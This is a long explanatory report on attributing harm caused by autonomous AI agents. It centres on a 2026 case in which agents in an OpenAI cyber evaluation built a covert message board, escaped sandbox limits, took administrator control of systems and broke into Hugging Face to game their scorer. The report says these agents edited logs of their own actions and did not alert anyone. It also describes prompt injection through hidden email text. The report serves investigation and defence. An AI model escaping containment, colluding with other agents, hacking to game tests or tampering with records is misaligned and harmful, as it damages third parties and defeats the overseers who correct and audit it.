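# How to tell machine-to-machine coordination from human instruction after an incident with autonomous systems

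## What has to be explained, and the possible explanations

Autonomous AI systems take actions, such as editing files, sending messages or buying things, without a person approving each step. When one of them causes harm, investigators have to work out how the action came about, a task called attribution. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an Australian government-funded framework, defines attribution as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it. A principal is the person or organisation on whose authority a system acts. The framework treats attribution for a single system as a matter of keeping records. Attribution is harder when several systems can affect one another, because one system's output may cause another's action.

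Observers can mistake human instruction for coordination between machines, or the reverse. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traced most of the supposedly spontaneous sensations on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to accounts with signs of human prompting. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had traded messages on a board that nobody had approved.

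### One deleted file

An invented example will introduce the terms. A company runs two agents on its own servers. The first agent's task is to free disk space, and the second's is to compile a monthly sales report. Both can read and write in a shared folder. One night the second agent writes a note there that the file of old orders is out of date and gets in the way of the report, and asks for the file to be removed. The first agent opens the note and deletes the file, which was the only copy of last year's orders.

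An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. Reid and colleagues break the loop into planning, acting and observing the result, after which it starts again. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, the harness, passes it instructions, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. Each such request is a tool call. In the example two of them matter, one to open the note and one to delete the file. (Reid and colleagues keep a separate word, scaffold, for the added software that supplies tools and memory. Many engineers use the two words interchangeably, and for an investigator "harness" can cover both.)

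A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to stop. It is easy to confuse a run with the model, because people tend to talk about "the AI" as if there were only one. When a file is deleted, a company can have forty runs of the same model going, each with its own task and its own history of what it has read, and only one of them that deleted the file.

A run's transcript records the instructions, the reasoning, the tool calls and their results, but it can differ from what happened in the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end the transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. So an investigator of the missing file would check the storage system as well as the transcript.

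The transcript may also include a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Here it might read, "The note asks for removal, the task is to free space, and the file is large, so I'll delete it." Such text will often be a good explanation of the action, but Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, caution that it does not always match the reasoning that led to the action. Perhaps the agent would have deleted any large file, with or without the note.

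### Four questions inside "who did it?"

Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, separates three things that people may mean when they ask who was responsible for a computer intrusion: the machine, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. In his example, an employee called Bill finds a spreadsheet gone, and network records show that his supervisor Susan's computer deleted it. Susan denies deleting it. She may have forgotten or be lying, or somebody may have tricked her into it or posed as her.

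With an agent there may be nobody at the keys, and the gap between the machine and the person needs filling in. That leaves four questions:

1. Which machine acted? The storage log ties the deletion to one of the company's servers. In an intrusion that crosses several computers the trail can be much longer, and it may peter out.
2. Which model and which run? The server hosted many runs that night. The model's name narrows the search, but only the transcript of the right run contains what this agent had read before the deletion.
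3. Which instruction? The candidates are the standing text that the company gives to all its agents (the system prompt), the task of freeing disk space, and the note in the folder.
4. Which person? One employee wrote the task, another gave the agent the right to delete files, and somebody else may have written the material that prompted the note.

Answering one of these questions often helps with the next but does not settle it. Lin makes the same point about his three, noting that identifying the machine may not reveal the person, and identifying the person may not reveal on whose behalf they acted. How far down the list an investigator has to go depends on the purpose. To stop further deletions, the company needs to identify the machine and the run. To prevent a repetition, it also needs to find the instruction, because shutting down one run does not remove a note that the next run will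 also read.

### Five explanations and their predictions

Once the run is known, the dispute is mostly about the third and fourth questions. The table lists five explanations for the missing file and what an investigator would expect to find in complete records if each were true.

| Explanation | What happened to the file | What the records should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operation: a person steers the system while it runs | An employee told the agent, during the run, to delete the file | Human input shortly before the action; changes of course that follow such input |
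| A human goal carried out without further direction | An employee asked for disk space, and the agent picked a large old file | An earlier instruction that covers the action or leads to it by traceable steps; no human input afterwards; the same deletion without the note |
| Emergent coordination: agents adjust to one another although nobody instructed them to | The second agent asked for the deletion and the first complied | A message or shared file that one agent wrote and the other read before acting; no instruction to cooperate; probably a different action without the note |
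| Planted instruction: a command hidden in material an agent reads | An outsider's document contained a command to remove the file | Outside text in the agent's input, followed by a departure from its task; no such departure in comparable runs that never received the text |
| Parallel behaviour: a shared cause produces similar actions without any exchange | Both agents, running on the same model, separately classed the file as useless | The same judgement in runs with the same model, task or schedule; no exchange before the action, even where a channel existed |

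Without records, the explanations are hard to separate. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this problem for posts on Moltbook. Each post *p* has a hidden value *z*, which is 0 if the agent produced the post autonomously and 1 if a human directed it. An outside observer sees only *X*, which consists of the text, its timing, the community, the votes and the replies. For any autonomous post, an operator could have written a private instruction in advance (write about this topic, in this style, at about this time) that would yield the same *X*. Both values of *z* are therefore compatible with *X*, and *Behind the Prompt* conjectures that *z* is not identifiable for a single post.

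The construction seems right, but it shows only that a hidden instruction is always possible, not how likely one is. The instruction needed to explain an odd, costly or pointless action may be far-fetched. The conjecture also assumes that the observer cannot see how the operator configured the agent, and Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that disclosing system prompts could partly resolve the problem. An investigator with the full transcript is in a much better position than a reader of public posts.

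The boundary between instructed and uninstructed action is blurred, even with the transcript. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a continuum from vague guidance ("be helpful") to exact dictation of a text, a place and a time. For the missing file, it runs from "free up some disk space" to "delete the old orders at midnight". A finding that "a human instructed the agent" would be true in both cases and would not distinguish them. Investigators would do better to state how much of the action the instruction covered: the deletion, the choice of file, or only the general aim.

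Planted instructions can also be hard to tell from a user's request or from coordination between agents. In EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed, hidden text in an email could lead the assistant to reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues observe that the public advisories do not make clear whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden command from a user's request, or recognised the command and complied anyway. Reid and colleagues describe how malicious instructions could also pass from one agent to the next in their messages. Suppose the second agent's note repeated a line from a supplier's email. The exchange between the two agents would look like coordination, but the instruction would have been planted in the email. The investigator has to find where the request began, which may be well before the last message.

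Outsiders probably confuse coordination with parallel behaviour more than any other pair of explanations, since both look like many systems doing the same thing at once. One risk that Reid and colleagues list separately is "correlated decision-making", in which many independent agents reach the same decision at the same time because they act on common signals. A flaw in one design can also recur in every copy of it. Similar agents may behave in parallel for these reasons, but *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) raises the possibility that similarity also makes shared goals and easy coordination more likely. If so, knowing that the agents share a model does little to distinguish the two explanations. Evidence that one agent's output reached another and changed what it did is much more useful.

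### Mixtures

The five explanations can apply to different parts of the same incident. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, people at OpenAI had set the tasks, and the agents devised the joint effort. An operator may steer a run for an hour and then leave it alone. Two agents may arrive at the same plan separately, through parallel behaviour, and begin to divide the work only after one finds the other's files.

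For this reason, it helps to ask about the goal, the cooperation and the harmful act separately, rather than asking whether the whole incident was human-directed or machine-directed. In the example, a human instruction explains why the first agent was looking for files to delete, but the note may explain why it chose this particular file.

Cooperation by design also needs to be distinguished from emergent cooperation. Reid and colleagues report that commercial coding agents already start worker agents and hand them parts of a job. Those workers coordinate, sometimes closely, but because a designer built the arrangement for that purpose, their coordination belongs under the human goal, however little the designer knew about the particular messages. If the workers start cooperating with agents outside the arrangement, and nobody told them to, that cooperation is emergent.

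### What "emergent" does and does not mean

Reid and colleagues use "emergent" for behaviour that arises from interaction between agents and that no single agent exhibits in isolation. An investigation into human instruction needs a narrower sense, in which coordination is emergent if nobody instructed the agents to coordinate. For example, if a designer tells five agents to argue until they agree, the group may settle on an answer that none of them would have given alone. This is emergent in the wider sense but not in the narrower one, because the designer told the agents to reach agreement.

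In the narrow sense, the word does not imply that the behaviour was surprising. A company that gives hundreds of agents the same hard task and a folder they can all write to has some reason to expect that they will use the folder to share work. Reid and colleagues include collusion and the formation of informal norms among the known risks of such systems. Someone who had read that list could have foreseen the behaviour without having asked for it.

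"Coordination" also does not imply a mind. Investigators can hardly avoid verbs like "ask", "comply" and "collude", but Reid and colleagues state that they use such terms to describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, with no claim about understanding or intent. Ezell and colleagues apply the same condition to their category of "cognitive errors", which covers observable flaws such as overlooking an input. In the example, one agent wrote a note and the other acted on it, and that finding holds whether or not either agent has any experience of cooperating.

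Coordination that nobody instructed still has human causes. Even if nobody told the agents to cooperate, their training may have made cooperation likely. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes. Some are system factors, such as the training data, the training methods, the system prompt and the harness. Others are contextual factors, which are the task, the tools and the information that reached the agent. People chose most of these. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions, and whether different instances colluded, and then to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

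### Instruction and responsibility

Establishing whether the coordination was emergent or instructed by a human does not settle who is to blame. Lin distinguishes "who did it?" from "who is to blame?" and holds that the second depends far more on law, policy and politics. He gives the example of a missile from the navy of an imaginary country, Elbonia, that damages an American ship in peacetime. The United States would hold Elbonia responsible. If Elbonia replied that the captain had acted without orders, it would have to demonstrate this, because by convention states answer for their armed forces. The absence of an instruction is then a possible defence, but the state is presumed responsible before anyone has established what the captain's orders were.

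Lin found no equally settled convention for cyber incidents. Reid and colleagues recommend that an identifiable party be answerable for each AI agent, including its actions and its guardrails, but they leave it to lawyers to decide how far existing legal doctrines cover what agents do. Under such a rule, the company would be answerable for the lost orders even if it could prove that the agents had arranged the deletion between themselves.

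The person who gave an instruction may not be the one to blame. The employee who wrote "free up disk space" did instruct the first agent, but may have done nothing wrong. A colleague who gave the agent permission to delete the only copy of a file issued no instruction, yet many people would blame the colleague first. Lin describes a similar problem in organisations whose leader states a broad intent and leaves the execution to others. When a subordinate goes further than the leader wanted, sincerely believing that this was the intent, it is hard to tell how responsibility is shared among them, even if everyone knows exactly what the leader said.

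## Identifying whose system acted

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, found an intruder in its production systems. It soon worked out that AI agents were behind the intrusion, but it could not tell from its detailed logs of the attack which organisation ran them. On July 20, OpenAI realised that the intrusion was connected to a problem in its own research systems, which it had thought was separate.

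### A message board inside a test

The agents were taking part in an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off the usual cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet. The sandboxes shared one service, a store of software packages that ran on a product called Artifactory.

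Agents had been leaving notes for each other in that store since May 12, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. In the first note, an agent asked whether anybody had a file it needed for its task but could not reach. Other agents found the notes, answered them and added their own.

OpenAI had several chances to recognize the problem. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package store as an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and took it down. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of the store, so OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the flaw and resumed its cyber evaluations on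 July 7. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at that point that the board existed or why it mattered.

A new board appeared on July 8. OpenAI dates the first entry to 16:01 UTC, while Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research whom OpenAI let examine the transcripts, say the main board was founded at about 23:00. The two times may well mark different stages of the same board, because the agent that started the main board had been making test entries for about seven hours before it wrote a message for other agents. In that message, it asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

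### The attack of July 11 to 13

Some agents had begun looking on Hugging Face for material that might help them with the test. On the morning of July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face login credentials left exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14.

At 04:38 UTC on July 11, an agent got a Hugging Face production server to return internal configuration data that should have stayed private. Within half an hour, live production credentials were on the board. At 16:07 that day, another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI estimates the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one server to administrative access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. By the end, they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

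Activity fell sharply at about 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process killed them but do not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym that week. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 on the message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13, and about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on one research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. The research model's share of all agents on the board was probably a little lower. OpenAI found 1,196 transcripts by searching for traces of the board,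 and 1,074 of them (90%) came from this model.

### What the victim could tell on its own

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous agent framework" that had performed many thousands of actions from many short-lived sandboxes. Hugging Face thought the framework was built on a security research harness. It said it did not know which model the framework used, but suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an openly available model without restrictions.

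Both suggestions were reasonable but wrong. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, which its own developer was testing with the safeguards deliberately turned off. The guess about the harness was much closer. A victim can apparently learn a lot about the kind of system that attacked it from the actions alone and still leave the right operator off its list of candidates.

Tracing the intrusion to the nearest machine or account would have been little better, because it would have led an investigator to two parties that had nothing to do with ExploitGym. Lin notes that identifying the machine may not identify the person responsible. The agents launched much of the attack from a sandbox they had taken over, which a customer of Modal, a cloud computing provider, was renting. They also stored stolen data and tools in an account on a hosting platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1, after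 finding the account's login details in a public archive of leaked text.

At least one trace was more direct. Wijk and colleagues mention that on July 10 Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, so it had probably logged OpenAI addresses before the break-in. But OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face and had ordinary reasons to connect to it. Anyone looking at those requests alone would have had little reason to link them to an attack launched from elsewhere a day later.

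The agents did not report themselves either. Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers to search all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six genuine cases, and the agent did not try to alert anyone in any of them.

### How the two investigations met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. It did not know that its own agents had carried out the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the events from OpenAI's conference talk, lists this contact under July 16.

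An alert changed this at 12:03 UTC on July 19. A monitoring tool had flagged unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents were by then breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI states that this activity contributed nothing to the Hugging Face compromise. Some of it came from a third model, which had found and reused stolen keys that the earlier agents had left behind. If the agents had stayed out of OpenAI's infrastructure that day, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate.

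Responders tied the alert to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the evaluation that afternoon. They also found that an earlier ExploitGym run had involved a file stored publicly on Organization 1's platform, and analyzing the file led them to a single account there. They preserved the account's contents before removing them from public view, and found credentials for Hugging Face among the preserved files.

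On July 20 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time to have those credentials rotated (cancelled and replaced). Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them while responding to the intrusion. It added that, during its investigation, it had also found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package store and the same Organization 1 account, both from OpenAI's side. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

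### What each match is worth

The match on the two credentials alerted OpenAI, but it is fairly weak evidence on its own because more than one intruder can steal the same credential. The agents had started from credentials that anybody could find on the public internet, and if the two that matched were among these, a second intruder could easily have had them too. Very few others could have had them if the agents took them from inside Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's account of the match does not specify which kind they were.

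How much the match shows also depends on why Hugging Face had rotated the two credentials. In its July 16 statement, Hugging Face said it was replacing the affected credentials and had also begun a wider, precautionary rotation, so a credential could have been on the list without any sign that the attacker had touched it. OpenAI writes that Hugging Face had detected these two as stolen. If that is accurate, they were not rotated merely as a precaution. Even so, OpenAI claims only that the match made it "possible that the two companies were investigating the same incident", which seems about right.

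The Organization 1 account is better evidence that there was one operation. Hosting platforms have many accounts, so two unrelated intruders would be unlikely to pick the same one in the same few days. The agents used it from July 9 to July 13, which covers the whole attack. But its login details were public, so a coincidence is possible. The account does not identify anyone by itself. It connected the intrusion to OpenAI only because OpenAI had already traced its own side of the account to ExploitGym runs.

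Of the three matches, only the hostname identified a party. The package store was an internal service, so an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use or mention it. If Hugging Face found the hostname among the attacker's own commands or files, it would be strong evidence that the attack had passed through OpenAI's research environment, though it would mean very little in ordinary customer traffic. However, an attacker who knew the hostname could plant it to throw suspicion on OpenAI.

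Together, the matches are much harder to explain away. A second intruder would have needed the same Hugging Face credentials and the same leaked account at the same time, and a reason to leave behind the hostname of OpenAI's package store. But OpenAI found the credentials inside the account, so two companies examining that account would likely find the same credentials. It is safer to count the account and its contents as one piece of evidence and the hostname as another.

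One alternative could have survived all three matches. Suppose an outsider had broken into OpenAI's package store and attacked Hugging Face from there. The hostname, the account and the credentials might all have matched in just the same way. OpenAI's tracing of the account to its own test runs already counted against this on July 20, and the agents' transcripts have since made it very hard to believe. The transcripts contain the steps of the attack as the agents took them, and Wijk and colleagues could trace nearly any message on the board to the agent that wrote it. (How complete those records are is a separate matter.)

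The transcripts also show that when Hugging Face cut the intruder off on July 13, agents in OpenAI's sandboxes noted that their Hugging Face credentials had stopped working, and one of them reported this to the board. Unlike a shared password or account name, this match connects an action that only the victim took to its effect on particular runs. Somebody who had merely copied OpenAI's hostname could not have produced it.

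OpenAI's admission also carries some weight, because a company has little to gain from claiming responsibility for an attack it did not commit. But OpenAI has an interest in how the attack is described, and it supplied most of the evidence about the agents, including the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. Its word is therefore more persuasive on whose agents they were than on, for example, how early it could have noticed them.

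None of the matches on July 20 identified a model. Agents on both models used the board, and one GPT-5.6 agent read protected data at Hugging Face with a credential that it had picked up there. The third model reused the stolen keys on July 19, which shows that different systems can use the same stolen material. Wijk and colleagues point out that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so the board is not distinctive either. OpenAI had to search its transcripts to find out which models and runs had taken part.

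### How long it took

According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*, which relays a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, the attacker went unidentified for about a week. That is correct counting from July 13, when Hugging Face cut the agents off, but other starting points are just as defensible and give very different results. The day counts in the table are the differences between the published dates.

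| Starting point | Date | Who could see it then | Days until the link on July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responders trace an alert to an ExploitGym run with a message board | June 27 | OpenAI | 23 |
| Agents reach the internet again after the rebuild | July 8 | OpenAI, in its logs | 12 |
| A Hugging Face production server first returns private data | July 11 | Both, in their logs | 9 |
| Hugging Face cuts the agents off | July 13 | Hugging Face | 7 |
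| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | July 16 | Everyone | 4 |
| OpenAI's monitoring tool raises the alert | July 19 | OpenAI | 1 |

The June 27 row is a little unfair to OpenAI as a measure of delay, because there was not yet an attack on Hugging Face to identify. It does indicate how long somebody at OpenAI had known of the behaviour behind the attack. By July 16, Hugging Face had published a description of an agent-driven attack by what looked like a security-research harness, and OpenAI was running thousands of agents on a security test that had already escaped its limits once. The last four days are therefore probably the best measure of how long it took to connect these two facts.

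When comparing this case with others, it makes sense to separate two delays. The victim discovered the first harm about two days after it occurred, and the operator was identified about seven days after that. Better monitoring by the victim can shorten the first delay. The second depended mostly on OpenAI in this case, because the victim could not search the transcripts of every AI company that might have been running agents that weekend.

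### From one agent to many

The public description of the attacker changed considerably over six weeks. In its July 16 statement, Hugging Face already used the word "swarm" for the sandboxes and the automated actions, but it did not claim that there were many agents. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system that nobody had yet named. After OpenAI's announcement, coverage mostly referred to a single agent. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* described one agent that freed itself from its test and got online.

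Hugging Face published its full technical timeline on July 27. Willison (2026) gives its title as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* in a post of the same name and calls it extremely detailed. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, dates the first to 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last to 14:14 on July 13. Even this timeline described the intruder as a single agent, "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models", in a passage that the forum user skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

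This timeline may not independently confirm OpenAI's account. Hugging Face says the intruder spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. That closely matches the 57.5 hours (2.4 days) between OpenAI's time for the first leak of private data and the last action in Hugging Face's logs. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's analysis, so the figures may agree partly because the two companies had already compared their records.

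Accounts of the incident began referring to agents in the plural in August, when OpenAI published its technical report and Wijk and colleagues published their findings. By August 29, Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) was describing roughly 1,200 agents that recruited one another for experiments.

Hugging Face had not been careless, because the 17,600 actions it could count could have come from either one agent or several hundred. The agents also shared tools and stolen credentials through the board. One would find a credential, a second would use it, and a third would download the files that the second had left in a public dataset. To Hugging Face, this must have looked much like a single intruder working through a list. The runs could be counted only once someone had the transcripts.

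This correction mattered more than any other to the question of coordination. While the attacker was assumed to be a single agent, there was nothing to coordinate, and the only question was whether a person had directed it. Only the developer's records showed that there had been hundreds of separate runs, each with its own task, which raised the question of what had brought them together.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

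Hugging Face, OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, but differ on what the agents were looking for.

The July 27 timeline describes an attempt to steal the answers to ExploitGym. Hugging Face writes in its summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), that "as far as we were able to infer", the agent inferred that reference solutions might be on Hugging Face's platform and broke in to take them. OpenAI gives much the same explanation in its August report. It classes the attack as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score, and describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

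Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to know the workings of the scorer, the program that would mark their answers. They reason that the agents had little need of the answers by then. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had concluded from the published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer in the wrong way. So they looked for a way to make a calculated answer pass as a legitimate one, and they hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how the scoring was done.

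The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer checked transcripts in this way. If Wijk and colleagues are right about the motive, several hundred agents broke into another company to get around this supposed check, when an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated answer.

Part of the evidence comes from the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of July 11, during the hour when the most new agents joined. AI analysis agents tagged 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most were tagged with both motives. When the analysis agents had to pick one main motive for each, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

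Those percentages deserve little weight. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect the tags closely, and warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since a record of an earlier attempt could be useful for its answer or for what it revealed about the marking. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The sample also leaves out the agents that started the search for Hugging Face credentials. Some agents had no definite plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that old logs might contain something new, that it had a large budget left, and that it could help the others.

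The agents' situation provides a stronger argument than the tags do. An agent that believes it already has the answer, but expects to fail because it obtained the answer improperly, gains more from learning how the task is marked than from another copy of the answer. OpenAI's figures fit this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents on the board were sure that their task could not be done in the intended way, and a reference solution would have been of limited use to them.

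Hugging Face could hardly have seen this from its logs, because an intruder that downloads private benchmark files leaves the same traces whether it wants the answers or the marking scheme. OpenAI had the transcripts, but its description may be broader because its report also covers earlier months, when agents did look for files and answers. The accounts therefore conflict less than they first appear to, though Wijk and colleagues' account is probably more accurate for July 11 to 13.

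The choice of target was also a possible clue to who operated the system. A private set of cybersecurity test problems is of little use to an ordinary criminal but valuable to a system taking such a test. Together with the guess about a security-research harness, this clue might have led Hugging Face to ask AI companies which of them had been running cyber evaluations that weekend. It would have been only a hint, since a rival developer or a curious researcher could want the same files, but it would have made OpenAI a candidate before July 20.

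## Securing the records and measuring what is missing

Nearly everything known about the agents' side of the Hugging Face attack comes from a copy of the message board and the transcripts of the runs that used it. OpenAI made the copy on July 20, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, and also selected the transcripts that outside investigators saw. To conclude from records like these that no person ordered the attack, investigators need to know how much is missing and whether an agent or a human could have changed the rest.

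### What to copy first

Investigators of computer intrusions usually start by copying the data that will disappear soonest. When the incident involves agents, they also need to check whether the system under investigation could have written to the record. The table lists six kinds of record, roughly in order of how quickly they disappear.

| Record | What it can show | Could the agent have written to it? |
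|---|---|---|
| Running memory and short-lived containers | Programs still running, files the agent made, passwords in use | Yes, nearly all of it |
| Shared storage | What agents left for one another, and when | Yes, and so could anyone else with access |
| Transcripts | What a run had read before it acted, and the reasoning it wrote | It writes its own text by design; it should not be able to change the rest |
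| Tool-call logs | Which requests the harness carried out, and what came back | Not if the log is kept out of the agent's reach |
| Network and login records | Which machine or account connected to what | Not unless it has gained administrator rights |
| Operator consoles | Who started, changed or stopped a run, and what they typed during it | Rarely, but the operator might |

A container is an isolated environment that a platform creates for one run and normally deletes afterwards. In the July test, containers also reset occasionally, which returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript. Messages it had already posted to the board remained. One agent found messages of its own that it had no memory of sending, and remarked on this in its chain of thought. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they lost 3–4% of the agents' activity after each agent found the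 board because of resets.

Stopping an agent to limit the damage can also destroy evidence. OpenAI says that in the first hours of July 20 its responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew to be compromised. With agents inside the company's systems, they could hardly have waited to copy everything first. When there is a little time, it is better to cut the network connection, then copy the memory and disks before shutting anything down.

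OpenAI had done something like this on July 5, when it took the compromised package store offline and preserved its storage. The replacement store was empty, and OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the switch had erased every message on the old board, but the preserved copy should still contain them. OpenAI probably also used that copy later to determine that agents first wrote a file to the store on April 20, well before anyone was looking for such files.

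Shared storage is worth copying whole. On their first visit, Wijk and colleagues started with a reconstructed set of 150,000 entries. The July 20 copy they later received contained about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of these, eight times the size of the first set, had names beginning with the letters that agents used to mark their messages. Most of the marked items were fragments, because agents had cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. Wijk and colleagues reassembled them into roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

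An investigator can start with the names on the messages, but any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one agent told the board that it had accidentally posted as another. To be sure who wrote a message, the investigator needs the transcript of the run that posted it.

The July 20 copy was also made rather late. By July 19, agents had administrator rights over the computers that ran the store, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try this earlier and fail. They think it unlikely that tampering materially changed the copy, but they could not check because they had no transcripts of the July 19 break-in.

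Investigators should find out which system wrote each log and where that system ran. Some agents found log files of their own actions inside their containers and edited them. The edits did not affect the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism. A tool-call log is most useful if it is recorded separately from the transcript. If the harness produces both from the same data, agreement between them proves very little.

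Login records may not show which run was responsible. OpenAI explains that many of its research workloads shared one credential for the package store by design, so a login with that credential did not identify a run. Network records were more useful in this case. Some agents in May had reached the web through a separate gateway, and OpenAI used the gateway's logs to time their first write to Hugging Face, on May 26, to the minute.

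Operator consoles are the programs people use to start, watch and stop runs. Their records are the most direct evidence of whether a person was steering, since they should include anything a person typed to an agent during its run. They can also explain events that no transcript covers, such as the mass stop on July 12. Wijk and colleagues could request data from OpenAI but had no direct access to its infrastructure, and the records of whatever system launched and stopped the runs might have explained the stop quickly.

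An agent can seldom alter a console's records, but the operator often can. Because the investigation also covers the operator's role, someone else should copy the records. OpenAI assured Wijk and colleagues that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and they noticed no sign of removals. That is reassuring, but it still depends largely on OpenAI's word.

The model and its harness also belong in the collection, because nobody can run the agent again without them. After the incident, OpenAI encrypted the research model and withdrew it from use, and the outside investigators could not query it.

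### Putting the records on one clock

Two computers' clocks rarely agree exactly. In an invented example, a harness logs a request to a shared folder at 02:13:50 and the reply at 02:13:54, while the storage log records the same request at 02:14:09. The storage system must have handled the request between the two harness times, so its clock was 15 to 19 seconds ahead. For a second request, the harness logs 02:20:10 and the reply at 02:20:11, while the storage log records 02:20:27, so the storage clock was 16 to 17 seconds ahead.

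If the harness sends a request at *s* and receives the reply at *r*, and the storage log records the request at *t*, the storage clock is ahead of the harness clock by at least *t* − *r* and at most *t* − *s*. Each further exchange can narrow this range. If two exchanges give ranges that do not overlap, one of the clocks has drifted or been reset, or one of the records is wrong. Investigators should keep the original times next to the corrected ones and convert everything to a single time zone, normally UTC.

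Timing is harder to establish when the record has no times for individual actions. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it could not recover the missing times with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a web page with the current date on it. They then spaced the steps evenly between each pair of such moments. If step 200 happened at 10:00 and step 300 at 10:10, step 250 is assigned 10:05.

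This goes wrong when steps differ greatly in length. If step 210 in that example was a download that took eight minutes, step 250 really happened at about 10:09. Estimates for steps before the first known time or after the last are less reliable, because they depend on extending the nearby pattern or on the approximate start and end times.

Wijk and colleagues tested the method by hiding known times one by one and predicting each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 such cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. As they point out, the test makes the method look better than it is, because known times tend to cluster and the test gives little evidence about the stretches where they are sparse.

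They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten of these were moments when the agent had seen a clock, and the reconstructed times were accurate to within seconds. The other ten fell between those moments, and their reconstructed times were accurate to within a few minutes. These ten are a better guide to an ordinary action, so it is safer to assume an error of a few minutes than one of 12 seconds. But ten is a small sample. If one estimate in twenty were badly wrong, a sample of that size would include none of the bad ones about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

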